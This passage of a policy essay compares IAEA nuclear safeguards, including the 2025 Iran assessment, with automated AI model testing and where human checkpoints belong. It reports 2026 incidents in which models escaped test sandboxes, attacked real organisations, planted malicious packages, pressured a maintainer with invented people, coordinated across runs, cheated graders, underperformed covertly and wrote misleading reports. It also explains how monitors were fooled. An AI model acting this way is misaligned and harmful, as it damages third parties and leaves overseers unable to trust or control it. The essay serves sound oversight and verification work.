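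Grossi had rejected that charge in New York the day before, when a journalist from IRNA, Iran's state news agency, put it to him. UNifeed's *UN / IAEA GROSSI PRESSER* (2025), the United Nations' video record, quotes him as saying that no one could believe a report would trigger military action, and that the assessment contained "nothing fundamentally different" from what the IAEA had been saying for many years.

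That second answer is only partly convincing. The IAEA had been asking about the particles since 2019, but the Institute for Science and International Security found new details in the assessment and a previously undisclosed judgment by the agency about the four sites.

The report probably did not cause the attack, since planning a bombing campaign on that scale would normally take much longer than the 13 days between them. But governments can still use a report to justify an attack they have already planned. Mona Ali Khalil, a former senior legal officer at the IAEA, wrote in PassBlue's *Palantir, Seemingly Everywhere All at Once* (2025) that Israel and the United States had done so, although in her reading the report had found no credible evidence of weaponisation. Grossi is responsible for what the assessment contains, but he could not control how governments used it.

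### The claim that software produced the findings

Khalil's essay also said that Palantir, an American data-analysis company that the CIA helped to fund, had "apparently" played a role in the IAEA's report through a project called Mosaic. The Ron Paul Institute, an American advocacy group, went further and said the June resolution was reportedly based on IAEA software that predicts nuclear threats. *Outside the system* (Byline Times, March 2026) still described Mosaic as Palantir's platform and the "analytical backbone" of the IAEA's work on Iran.

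Mosaic was the IAEA's own project to modernise the safeguards department's computer systems. According to the IAEA (2018), it ran for three years, cost €41 million, employed 150 in-house specialists and produced more than 20 applications. Many of these do office work, such as processing states' declarations and retrieving old inspection records. Others collect public information, and with them the IAEA went from gathering tens of thousands of items a year to 140 million.

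Bloomberg's *Peter Thiel in Eye of Iran Storm as Deadline Looms for Trump* (2018) reported that Palantir's tool was at the "analytical core" of Mosaic, where it mapped links between people, places and nuclear material. The tool helped the IAEA plan and justify unscheduled inspections, of which there had been 60 in Iran since 2016. Software therefore had some influence on where inspectors went, but this does not mean that it decided what they found there.

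The 2018 article also contained a more serious warning from Andreas Persbo, who ran Vertic, a verification group in London. He said that an analyst who entered a false assumption without marking it as doubtful would get a false result. If a forged file named three people and two companies as partners in a secret project, software that links every pair would draw ten lines on its map, all from one forgery. An analyst who looked only at the map might take them for ten separate pieces of evidence. To find the mistake, someone would have to trace each line back to its source.

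An error of this kind could have affected parts of the 2025 assessment, since the IAEA used all the information it had. But the central evidence came from inspectors, who had visited the sites and found the particles, and from officials, who had spent six years asking Iran about them. Nineteen governments then voted for the finding of non-compliance, a step that the software theory leaves out.

Grossi answered the claim in late October 2025, saying that the IAEA did not blindly follow the conclusions of "some mysterious AI platform", according to Citizen Portal's *Grossi* (2025). He said that AI helped staff filter and order scientific publications and other open information, but that staff carried out the inspections and drew the conclusions. His exact words are less certain here than in his reply about the war, because Citizen Portal's article is a machine-generated summary and UNifeed's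 published extracts from his New York press conference do not include this answer.

In his reported answer, he denied that software replaced inspectors but did not deny that the IAEA used it. That is consistent with the limit from the department's January 2025 workshop that AI should not recommend safeguards conclusions.

### Why it mattered who had reached the finding

Iran could dispute the assessment because people were responsible for each part of it. Inspectors could explain where they took a sample, and laboratory staff could explain how they analysed it. Grossi had taken part in the talks with Iran and signed off the result, so a reporter from Iran's state news agency could question him about it in public. If a program had produced the finding as a score, he could have explained little beyond how the IAEA had used the program. The argument would then have been about Palantir, whose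 co-founder Peter Thiel has close ties to Donald Trump. Diplomats had already raised those ties with Bloomberg in 2018.

People's interests can also affect their judgment, and Grossi was a candidate for UN Secretary-General. At the New York press conference, he mentioned the suspicion that he was trying to please a certain country, and replied that pleasing one country would displease others. His reply is somewhat persuasive, because each of the Security Council's five permanent members can veto a candidate, and two of them had voted against the resolution. Governments could at least consider his motives, because they knew the judgment was his.

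Outsiders cannot name most of the analysts behind the assessment or read the internal evaluation reports, so they have to rely largely on Grossi's word about how much the software contributed. The IAEA could make his answer easier to check by recording which evidence a program selected and who traced it to its source. Auditors could then examine that record without exposing confidential information about Iran.

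## How AI models are tested automatically and where people decide

A model evaluation tests what an AI model can do or tends to do. Software usually runs the test and grades the results, so hundreds of runs can finish with nobody watching. People still choose the tasks, set up the test and decide what the results mean.

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests the most capable models, was running a routine cybersecurity test when some of the models began to target real people and organisations. Because of this, the test is unusually well documented. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how staff had prepared the test and found the problem.

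In an evaluation of this kind, the work divides roughly as follows:

| Step | Software | People |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing tasks | Little | Decide which ability to test and how hard to make it |
| Setting up | Creates the simulated network | Write the instructions; decide on internet access and safety filters |
| Running | Starts and records each run | Respond to alerts |
| Grading | Compares answers, or has another model score them | Write the scoring rules; decide how to count cheating |
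| Reading transcripts | Flags suspicious ones | Examine those and check what the software missed |
| Writing up | Can produce a draft | Decide what the results support |
| Signing off | None | Approve the text |

### Preparing and running the test

AISI wanted to compare an existing "cyber range", a simulated computer network, with a new one. It gave each model a challenge, such as finding a protected piece of data, and let it work as an agent, taking many steps by itself. Staff tested seven models in 122 runs, including 43 with Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

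Choosing tasks gets harder as models improve. In June, METR (2026), an American nonprofit that evaluates AI models, ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and still could not put an upper limit on what the model could do. METR would have needed more hard tasks, which people have to write and try out first.

AISI's staff decided to give the agents access to the open internet, as a human attacker would have, and to switch off the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Both choices were common practice, because evaluators want to know the most a model can do. The agents ran inside a sandbox, a sealed-off set of virtual machines, which protected AISI's other systems but not the rest of the internet.

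Staff also made a mistake in the prompt, which in a number of runs wrongly led the agent to conclude that it could solve the challenge only by going beyond the intended limits. Software will run a faulty prompt just as it would a correct one. But the mistake does not fully explain what followed, because some agents went beyond the limits even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

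Between 25 and 28 July, agents took 19 such actions in 10 of the 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

On the morning of 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Nobody was monitoring the evaluation itself. Staff started reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and stopped every run within an hour of the alert. AISI is now adding monitoring that can block an action during a test, and requires staff to justify internet access each time instead of granting it by default.

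### Grading the results

When a task has one right answer, such as a hidden string of characters the agent has to find, a program can grade it by comparing the agent's answer with the stored one. For an essay or a research plan, evaluators often have another model grade the work against written criteria, and people then need to check some of that model's grades.

However, a model can give a correct answer without doing the task. In June 2026, METR (2026) found more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR found that the model's final score depended heavily on how METR detected and treated such attempts.

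Suppose a model passes 30 of 50 tasks, and reviewers find that it cheated on six of the 30. Evaluators could report three different scores:

- counting the six as passes: 30 ÷ 50 = 60%
- counting them as failures: 24 ÷ 50 = 48%
- leaving them out: 24 ÷ 44 ≈ 55%

Software can calculate all three, but a person has to choose which one fits the question the test was meant to answer. Evaluators who want to know whether a model could do dangerous work might want to rerun the tasks with the loophole closed.

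The AISI test had a less obvious grading problem. Evaluators usually treat each run as a separate measurement, but these runs were not fully separate. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them.

Low scores can also be misleading, because a model may underperform without disclosing this in its output. OpenAI reported this in November 2026 in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*.

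### Reading the transcripts

A transcript records what the model wrote during a run, the commands it gave and the output those commands returned. It often includes the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting. Evaluators use transcripts to find cheating, broken tasks and harmful actions that do not show up in a score.

There are usually too many transcripts for people to read. CAISI, the US government's AI testing body, decided that it could not search every transcript for cheating by hand, so it had language models review them. CAISI, AISI and others have since written a joint paper on how to build such tools, called scanners. According to a summary by NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, evaluators prepare the transcripts, design a scanner and validate it, repeating the last two steps until the scanner works well enough. They can validate it by having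 people label some transcripts first and then comparing its results with those labels.

After the July incident, AISI reviewed all 122 runs with automated scanning and expert reading. Agents had gone out of bounds in ten of them. If staff had read only ten runs chosen at random, they would have had about a 41% chance of missing all of the out-of-bounds runs. They would have had a 92% chance of missing any particular one, which matters because one agent's activity accounted for most of the serious behaviour.

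### Writing up and signing off

The company that made the model often has a say in the published result. For its September 2026 evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) wrote the first draft of the summary. Anthropic could then review and edit it, and METR approved the final version for the document Anthropic published with the model. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post.

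The company can also supply much of the evidence. In the Mythos 5.1 evaluation, METR relied mainly on what Anthropic told it, including scores on 212 standard tests, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR supplemented this with its own tests during ten business days of access to the model. It could judge whether Anthropic's figures were plausible, but it could not have rerun the 212 tests in that time.

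### Tests that reached real systems

On 30 July 2026, two days after AISI's alert, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during tests. In September, Anthropic published a longer assessment that added a fourth incident.

All four happened in exercises built by the same outside partner. Each model had to retrieve a secret piece of text from a fictional target. The prompts stated that the model had no internet access, but someone had misconfigured the environment and left internet access open. The prompts also did not specify which systems were in bounds.

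| Model | What it did |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the main public library of Python software; 15 systems installed it |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target, copied user data and deleted records |
| Unreleased research model | Broke into outside accounts, then stopped when it recognised that they were real |
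| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task |

The seven runs involved each lasted about 10 to 34 hours. Anthropic believes none of this would have happened if the environments had been cut off from the internet as intended.

A program can check that without understanding the model. Before each batch of runs, it could try to open a public web page from inside the test machine and stop the evaluation if the page loads. This would have exposed the contradiction between the prompts and the network in seconds. It would not have helped AISI, which had opened the connection on purpose. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also points out this difference. In AISI's case, someone needed to ask whether a decision made for weaker models was still safe. The result of a connection check can also become out of date during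 a run. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment.

Checking whether a task is solvable takes more work. A person can confirm that the intended route works from start to finish by attempting it, or a program can do so by replaying a known solution. AISI is adding these checks. Anthropic has set requirements for outside partners who test unreleased models without the usual filters.

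#### How Anthropic found the incidents

Anthropic's first search relied on an AI agent and covered about 141,000 transcripts. It missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Staff came across that set in August while gathering material for METR's planned independent investigation of the incidents. In it they found the fourth incident, from a run about seven months earlier, in January.

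The company then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. At one minute each, human review would have taken about 153,000 hours, or some 90 years of one person's working time. It would probably have taken longer, because a run might have lasted all day.

This second search found the four known incidents again and nothing else as serious. That is reassuring, but four cases are a weak test. A scanner that misses 30% of such incidents would still find all four about a quarter of the time (0.7⁴ ≈ 24%). Staff who already know the four can also hardly avoid designing the search around them. Planting altered transcripts that the scanner's designers have not seen would be a better test.

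Automated readers can also be misled by a model's reasoning, which a larger search would not fix. When Anthropic tried its new chain-of-thought monitors on the old transcripts, they missed the Mythos 5 incident. The model had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, and the monitor accepted this reasoning. Monitors that looked for dangerous actions and blocked them live did reliably catch this behaviour.

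#### How Anthropic's explanation changed

People had accepted the same reasoning. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had apparently attacked real targets after mistaking them for simulated ones. According to a list of criticisms reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the company gave Congress a similar explanation and later walked it back.

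In September, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said it believed. Its researchers had edited the evidence in the transcript and rerun Mythos 5 from points partway through. When they made it clearer that the internet was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly carried on. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers concluded that the model had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in a biased way to justify continuing. They found no sign that it had tried to hide what it did or had any goal beyond its task.

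The misconfiguration let the models get out, but it doesn't explain why they kept attacking. To study that, Anthropic deliberately built a faulty exercise with no legitimate solution. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of attempts, and two newer models did so in about 30%. The newer models always stated first that they were in a simulation. They were right, so it is hard to know what they would do on a real network.

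### When AI agents write up their own work

An experiment by the research group Epoch AI gives evaluators a reason to check closely any report that an AI agent writes from thousands of transcripts. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how the group asked two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to invent a better method for training AI. Each model had 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips. The researchers compared the results with a technique that people had recently published and neither model had seen.

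On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of the human technique's gain, but its method slowed training and some of its score came from steps that the rules did not allow. After the researchers corrected for both, the figure fell to 15%. Contrary to its write-up, Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both models had inflated their scores by repeating almost identical training runs and keeping good results. Suppose a useless method scores 50 on average, and chance typically moves a run up or down by two points. The best of ten runs will average about 53, which looks like a gain of three points. Fable 5 wrote in its notes that its repeats were "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. It mentioned the repeats only in passing in its write-up, and Sol did not mention them in its own.

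The write-ups also made old ideas look new. A later model, GPT-6 Astra, scored higher by partly recreating the human technique. It had probably seen the technique in training but did not mention where it came from.

Owen and Bye note that the agents' write-ups were not directly untrue but left things out, so a reader who checked each sentence against the reported figures could have found nothing wrong. The researchers had to count the runs in the transcripts themselves. They could not tell how far the models had intended to mislead, but anyone relying on the write-ups would have been misled regardless.

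### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

As well as testing single models, outside evaluators have begun to check a company's whole argument that its models are safe. Anthropic's 186-page *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes a section on misalignment, in which a model acts on aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic concluded that the risk of catastrophe was low, arguing that its models were unlikely to be very good at acting covertly, that severe hidden misalignment running through all of a model's behaviour was very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably prevent much of the remaining harm. Claude, Anthropic's own model, also reviewed the assessment, and the section includes its review.

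On 20 October, METR published an outside review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it, but did neither. METR made minor changes after the company's comments but did not change its conclusions.

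METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but it based this mainly on the models' limited abilities and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

These two judgments fit together because a catastrophe would require a model that is both misaligned and capable enough to cause one:

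risk = chance of misalignment × chance that a misaligned model could cause a catastrophe

As an invented example, suppose the evidence is so poor that the first number could be anything from 1% to 50%. If the second number is 0.1%, the risk is at most 0.05%, and better evidence about misalignment would hardly matter. If a later model raises the second number to 20%, the risk could be anywhere from 0.2% to 10%. The example shows why METR could accept Anthropic's conclusion about the models of July 2026 without accepting that the same methods would work for stronger ones.

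The internal report also contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, and these led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR's best guess did not change, because it was based on the models' limits, but the examples reduced confidence in a safeguard that Anthropic would have to rely on once those limits no longer held. Readers of the public report cannot see the examples and have to trust METR's account of them.

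METR then got much more access to review a different section, on AI that speeds up AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

METR's greater access did not let outsiders see more of the reasons for its conclusions. According to its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to withhold information that could help competitors. METR was allowed to disclose that evidence had been redacted and whether the redactions mattered, and it listed the important evidence it could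 and could not discuss. It warned that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations. Another expert with the same files might therefore have reached a different view, and outsiders cannot check this.

### Who has the authority to test

As of December 2026, no international body appears to have legal authority to test AI models worldwide without their developers' consent. The European Union comes closest, because its AI Act allows the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose models that companies offer in the EU and to request access to them. This power does not extend to models that a company in the United States or China develops and uses only in its own country.

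AISI and CAISI are national bodies, and METR is a private organisation that works under agreements with the companies it evaluates. In October, Anthropic could have stopped METR from publishing its review. The IAEA does not need a plant operator's permission to report what its inspectors find, because the state has accepted inspection in its safeguards agreement. Governments have not yet made a comparable agreement for AI models.

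## Which human checkpoints would carry over to automated AI model testing

In each of the IAEA cases, equipment recorded something and people had to decide what it meant. They asked the operator, measured the material again and judged whether the answers were good enough.

The obstacle was different in each case. In the 2011 test, an inspector did not report the planted flask, and in Ukraine, a communications link broke. In Iran, the government kept the recordings and later closed the bombed sites. Better software might help an inattentive inspector, and a satellite link can replace a broken cable, but neither can give inspectors access that a government refuses.

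A human checkpoint is a point where a named person or body must examine a result or make a decision before the result goes further. Each of the nine checkpoints below works in nuclear safeguards because of some condition, such as a legal right or a physical fact, and carries over to AI testing only if that condition holds there too. The comparison assumes an international agreement under which software tests models at AI companies and an inspectorate reports to governments. No such agreement exists, so the conclusions about what carries over are inferences from the nuclear cases and the AI tests of 2026, except where a source is named.

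### Equipment, records and declarations

Technicians confirm that a camera was running and that its pictures are authentic, so that the IAEA doesn't mistake a missing record for a period when nothing happened. They can do this because the IAEA chose the camera, sealed its housing and controls its keys. AI tests allow similar checks. A program can confirm that every run finished and that the test machine had no internet connection. It can also check whether the model under test is the one the company declared by computing a hash of the model, a short fingerprint that changes if any number in the file is altered.

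If the test runs on the company's own computers, someone there could feed the test software false answers, and the software would sign them, just as a surveillance camera would sign a picture of a faked scene. The checkpoint therefore carries over only if the inspectorate controls the machine that runs the test. A person must also approve the setup, because a program that compares the settings with the plan cannot detect when a deliberate choice, such as AISI's open internet connection, is unwise.

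Inspectors examine flagged records to weed out false alarms and unflagged ones to find what the software missed. Both checks require them to recognise a cask when they see one. Experts can likewise recognise what happened in many AI transcripts. A reviewer can see that Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public library without being a better hacker than the model. Deliberately poor work is much harder to spot. Reviewers also need a record of the model's actions that is separate from its own account, because Anthropic's staff and one of its monitors both accepted the model's statements that it was in a simulation. With such a record, the checkpoint carries over for harmful actions, but reviewers would still miss many subtler faults.

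Inspectors compare records with a declaration to catch events that look ordinary. A cask leaving a pond is suspicious only if the operator did not declare it. This works because the safeguards agreement specifies what a state must report. AI companies publish reports on their models but largely choose what goes into them, so this checkpoint needs to be redesigned. An agreement could require a company to state, before testing, the model's hash, the amount of computing used to train it, the tools it can use and its scores on specified tests. If the company declared a 20% success rate on a hacking test and the inspectorate measured 45%, the company would have to explain the difference.

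*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) borrows the IAEA's distinction between checking that a declaration is correct and checking that it is complete. Testing a declared model can show whether the declaration is correct but not whether it is complete, because the company may have a stronger model that it never declared.

### Visits, separate roles and explanations

Unannounced visits, like the one that exposed the undeclared connection at Fordow, can catch an operator who follows the rules only when inspectors are expected. Surprise works at an enrichment plant because staff need time to return pipework to its declared layout. An AI company could load a different model in minutes, so even the two hours' notice of an unannounced IAEA inspection would be too long.

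Inspectors could test the model that customers use, at random times and through ordinary accounts that the company could not link to them. If its answers differed markedly from those in the official test, the company might have substituted another model. This would not work for a model that the company uses only internally, so the inspectorate would need people or equipment on the premises to check it.

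In IAEA safeguards, inspectors remove metal seals and examiners in Vienna check them. Having one person collect evidence and another verify it protects against honest mistakes and outside pressure. In AI testing, one team could run the tests and another could grade the original transcripts, with the company choosing neither team. This checkpoint carries over easily, but companies and evaluators rarely work this way now. Companies have a lot of influence over who tests their models and how. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) says that safety claims still rest entirely on evaluations that companies produce or on assessors they select, though "entirely" is an overstatement because AISI and CAISI are government bodies.

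The Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust*, published in September 2026, argues that a verifier whose country hosts leading AI companies might go easy on them or use an inspection to spy on rivals. It proposes Australia as a contributor because the country has no such companies, but concedes that China would not see a US ally as neutral. Countries without leading AI companies may also have fewer people who can do the work.

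Asking the inspected party to explain an anomaly protects it from an inspector's misreading. In safeguards, the inspector can usually check the explanation against something physical, such as a flask at the dry store. AI evaluators can often run the test again, whereas the IAEA cannot recover what a failed camera missed. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that the IAEA's common response to some ambiguous findings is to re-establish a plant's physical inventory, which is slow and costly. Repeating a few hundred AI runs would usually be cheaper.

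The checkpoint carries over for the company's staff, who can produce records and be held accountable for them. It fails if evaluators ask the model and treat its answer as evidence, because that answer is only more output from the system being tested.

### Evaluation, report and decision

A state evaluation group can catch an error from a single source, such as a forged document, by comparing that source with samples, satellite images and trade records. The comparison is useful only if the sources are independent. An AI evaluation team could combine test scores, transcripts, incident reports, interviews and records of computing use, but most of these would come from the company, as in METR's September evaluation of Mythos 5.1. The team approach carries over, but the agreement would have to give the team sources the company does not control.

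The Director General is personally answerable for the finding in his report, so governments and journalists can ask whether it goes beyond the evidence. He can report bad news because the state cannot veto the text. METR, by contrast, needed OpenAI's approval to publish its results on GPT-5.6 Sol. An AI agreement could copy the IAEA's rule almost word for word, but until governments adopt such an agreement, the head of a testing body may have to negotiate over what to publish.

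The IAEA Board of Governors' decision keeps a technical finding separate from the political question of what to do about it. That decision depends on states having accepted the Board's authority. No international body has that authority over AI, so this checkpoint does not currently carry over to AI model testing.

National governments can act alone. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, writes that two of the most capable American models were unavailable worldwide for 18 days in June because of the US government. The US government acted far faster than the IAEA Board, which took almost 15 months to move from finding Iran in non-compliance to reporting it to the Security Council. But users everywhere lost access to the models, and other governments had no vote. An international board might need to let the head of the inspectorate order a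 short pause that would lapse unless the board confirmed it.

| Checkpoint | What makes it work in safeguards | Verdict for AI testing |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment and authenticity | The IAEA controls its instruments | Carries over if the inspectorate controls the test machine |
| Flagged and unflagged records | Inspectors recognise what they see | Carries over for harmful actions, much less for subtle faults |
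| Declaration | States must report set quantities | Needs redesign |
| Unannounced visits | Hiding a change takes time | Needs redesign |
| Separate collector and verifier | Different people do the two jobs | Carries over |
| Explanation | Physical evidence can confirm the answer | Carries over for the company, fails for the model |
| Team evaluation | The sources are independent | Carries over if the team has its own sources |
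| Director General's report | The state cannot veto it | Carries over once an agreement protects it |
| Board's decision | States have accepted its authority | Fails until governments create such a body |

### How many transcripts people would have to read

Inspectors cannot measure every item in a large store, so they calculate how many to check at random. Lu, Sanborn and Teichmann, in *An Integrated Approach for Multi-Level Sample Size Determination*, give a formula consistent with IAEA practice:

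n = N(1 − β^(1/d))

Here N is the number of items, d is the number of defective ones, β is the accepted chance of missing all of them, and n is the number to check. Suppose an automated test produces 10,000 transcripts, ten of them faulty, and the inspectorate wants a 95% chance of finding at least one. Then β is 0.05:

n = 10,000 × (1 − 0.05^(1/10)) = 10,000 × (1 − 0.7411) ≈ 2,590

At ten minutes each, reading them would take about 430 hours, or eleven weeks of one person's time. The formula is a close approximation. Krieger and Burr, in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*, found that it gives either the exact number or up to three too many. For the sealed room with 40 cans and four dummies, it gives 18 cans for a 90% chance of picking at least one dummy, and the exact answer is 17.

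The result depends heavily on d:

- 100 faulty transcripts: read about 300
- 10 faulty transcripts: read about 2,590
- 1 faulty transcript: read 9,500

In safeguards, d has a physical basis. A thief needs four of those cans to get a significant quantity, so inspectors can plan to detect the loss of four. AI testing has no such minimum. A single run in which a model attacks a real company may matter on its own, and to be 95% sure of finding it, people would have to read 95% of the transcripts.

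The formula also assumes that the items are alike. Jaech and Donoho (1989), in *Sample Sizes for Attributes Inspection When Strata are Heterogeneous*, point out that this is generally not quite true even of nuclear material. Transcripts vary far more, since some record a few commands and others a whole day's work. Evaluators could group them by length or by the tools the model used, then sample each group separately.

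The list of transcripts must also be complete, and the company must not be able to influence which ones are selected. A random sample from Anthropic's first search would have given no information about the set of runs the search left out.

Finally, the reader must recognise a fault when she sees one. Suppose readers recognise only two in three, the share of inspectors who reported the planted flask in 2011. The chance of finding at least one of the ten faulty transcripts by reading 2,590 then falls from 95% to about 85%. Reading about 3,880 would restore the 95% chance. But if only one transcript is faulty, even reading all 10,000 gives only a 67% chance of finding it. Lu and colleagues make the same point about imperfect instruments, that a larger sample helps only if the instrument is good enough to reach the goal at all.

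A calculation for spent fuel shows how inspectors can plan for this. Krieger, Aymanns and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Sampling Plans for Inventory Verification of Spent Fuel Ponds*, considered a pond with 2,500 fuel assemblies, each made of 96 thin rods. A thief could get 8 kilograms of plutonium by taking four whole assemblies or by taking one rod from each of 384. Inspectors have three instruments:

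| Instrument | Time per assembly | Smallest theft it detects | Assemblies to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handheld viewer | 3 seconds | All the rods | 172 |
| Digital camera | 1 minute | 30% of the rods | 543 |
| Gamma-ray scanner | 7 minutes | One rod | 379 |

Together, these checks have a 90% chance of detecting the theft however the thief divides it up, but they take an experienced inspector 53 hours, which Krieger and colleagues call unrealistic. Evaluators could plan transcript reading in the same way, skimming many transcripts and having experts read fewer of them slowly. They would have to work out which faults each kind of reading can detect, because skimming 2,590 transcripts gives no assurance about a fault that takes an hour to recognise.

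### Where the comparison breaks down

Stealing 8 kilograms of plutonium reduces the stock by that amount, whereas copying a model leaves the original unchanged, so an inspector who checks the declared copy finds nothing wrong. A hash is better than a seal at showing that a file has not changed, but it does not help inspectors find other copies.

Companies can also change a model within days by training it further or giving it new tools. METR tested Mythos 5 in June 2026 and was already evaluating its successor for a September report. The IAEA's yearly conclusion can reach the Board 17 months after an event. In that time, an AI company might replace a model several times. A conclusion about a model should therefore lapse when the company makes certain changes.

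The US Food and Drug Administration does something similar for medical devices that use AI (Rost, 2026, *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*). It approves in advance a range of changes the manufacturer may make and specifies which changes require a new review.

#### Nothing to weigh

The IAEA can calculate a material balance, which compares the plutonium a facility should have with what inspectors find, because plutonium has mass. A model's ability to do harm has no agreed unit, so evaluators cannot make the same comparison for a company. Chips are the nearest substitute. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reports that several researchers favour tracking chips because they are tangible and come from a few suppliers.

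Suppose a company's data centre has 10,000 chips, which can supply 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If the company declares 6.9 million chip-hours of training, customer use and idle time, 300,000 are unaccounted for, enough to run all the chips for 30 hours. Inspectors could ask what the chips were doing. But this accounting would measure only how much computing the company had used. A company might train a dangerous model with computing it had fully declared, so inspectors would still have to test the model.

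#### Models that recognise a test

An operator might behave differently under inspection, and an AI model, unlike plutonium, may do so too. Rost cites research in which models recognised evaluations with up to 80% accuracy.

Suppose a model does something harmful in 1% of ordinary tasks. If it behaved the same way in tests, 300 runs would have a 95% chance of showing the harm at least once. If it recognises 80% of tests and behaves well in those, the rate in tests falls to 0.2%, and 300 runs have only a 45% chance. Evaluators would need about 1,500 runs to restore the 95% chance, and no number of runs would be enough if the model recognised every test.

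More realistic tests would help, although AISI's July test showed the danger of giving a model real internet access. Evaluators could also examine records of ordinary use, where the model has less reason to suspect a test, as long as they protect customers' privacy.

#### Graders with the same flaws

The IAEA can back up a camera with a seal because a broken lamp can leave the camera without a usable picture but does not damage the seal. AI graders may not fail independently, because companies often train their models on similar text with similar methods. A grader from the same family as the model under test may accept the same bad argument that the model does.

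If two graders each miss 10% of faults and their mistakes are independent, 1% of faults get past both. If the second grader misses half of the faults the first one missed, 5% get past both. Using graders from different companies should reduce the overlap but would not remove it. Evaluators can measure the remaining overlap by planting faults that people designed without help from any of the graders.

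This is also the best reason for keeping people in the process. They make plenty of mistakes, but probably not the same ones.

### Published views on an IAEA for AI

In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) reviewed how states verify nuclear treaties and expressed "qualified optimism" about verifying AI treaties. Baker argued that, with enough preparation, the main difficulties of verifying rules on AI training would be no worse than ones states had already managed. The preparation would include developing ways to inspect chips without exposing company secrets and setting up a modest first system that governments could expand later. Baker did most of this research as a contractor with OpenAI's policy research team.

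Baker's optimism applies to large training runs on specialised chips, where mechanisms in the chips would record how companies use them. One of Baker's example rules would stop a training run once the model's hacking ability reached a set level on an objective benchmark. Chips could help verify that the run had stopped, but someone would still have to run the benchmark and judge whether the model had performed below its ability. Baker acknowledged that nuclear verification has no obvious equivalent to checking software. The study therefore supports counting chips more than it supports automated model testing.

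Baker's review of the IAEA's record found that states with only a comprehensive safeguards agreement repeatedly built secret facilities without the agency noticing. It found no known major failure where an Additional Protocol was also in force, but almost no state had tried to cheat under one. The IAEA has since lost track of Iran's highly enriched uranium. It reported this openly, so the failure was one of access rather than detection.

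Baker also found that in Syria, North Korea and Iran, the IAEA began investigating secret sites mainly because of tips from national intelligence agencies. None of the nine checkpoints provides such tips. For AI, tips might come from employees, and an agreement could protect those who tell inspectors about an undeclared model.

Later proposals often treat the IAEA as a starting point. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) ranks the IAEA and the chemical weapons regime as the strongest precedents for binding rules on AI. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) defends the IAEA against critics who call it a failure, citing its success in building consensus on safeguards and monitoring compliance. It adds that the first safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors, and that 178 of the 193 UN members now belong to the agency.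 Membership shows that governments accept the IAEA, but not that it would catch a state determined to cheat. The history of gradual growth is more useful because it suggests that governments could start with a few tests of the most capable models.

The most serious objection to the comparison is Rost's argument that verifying a model's abilities requires comparable ability. An inspector can count centrifuges without being as capable as the people who built them. Tests of a model also cannot prove that it lacks an ability, only show that it has one.

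The second point also applies to the IAEA, which cannot prove that a state has no secret plant. The first is persuasive for hidden sabotage in advanced research, where a reviewer may be unable to follow the work, but less so for actions with visible effects. Inspectors could verify that a model had sent data to an outside server even if they could not have written the code. An agreement could therefore rely on human review more for checking models' actions than for assessing their capabilities.

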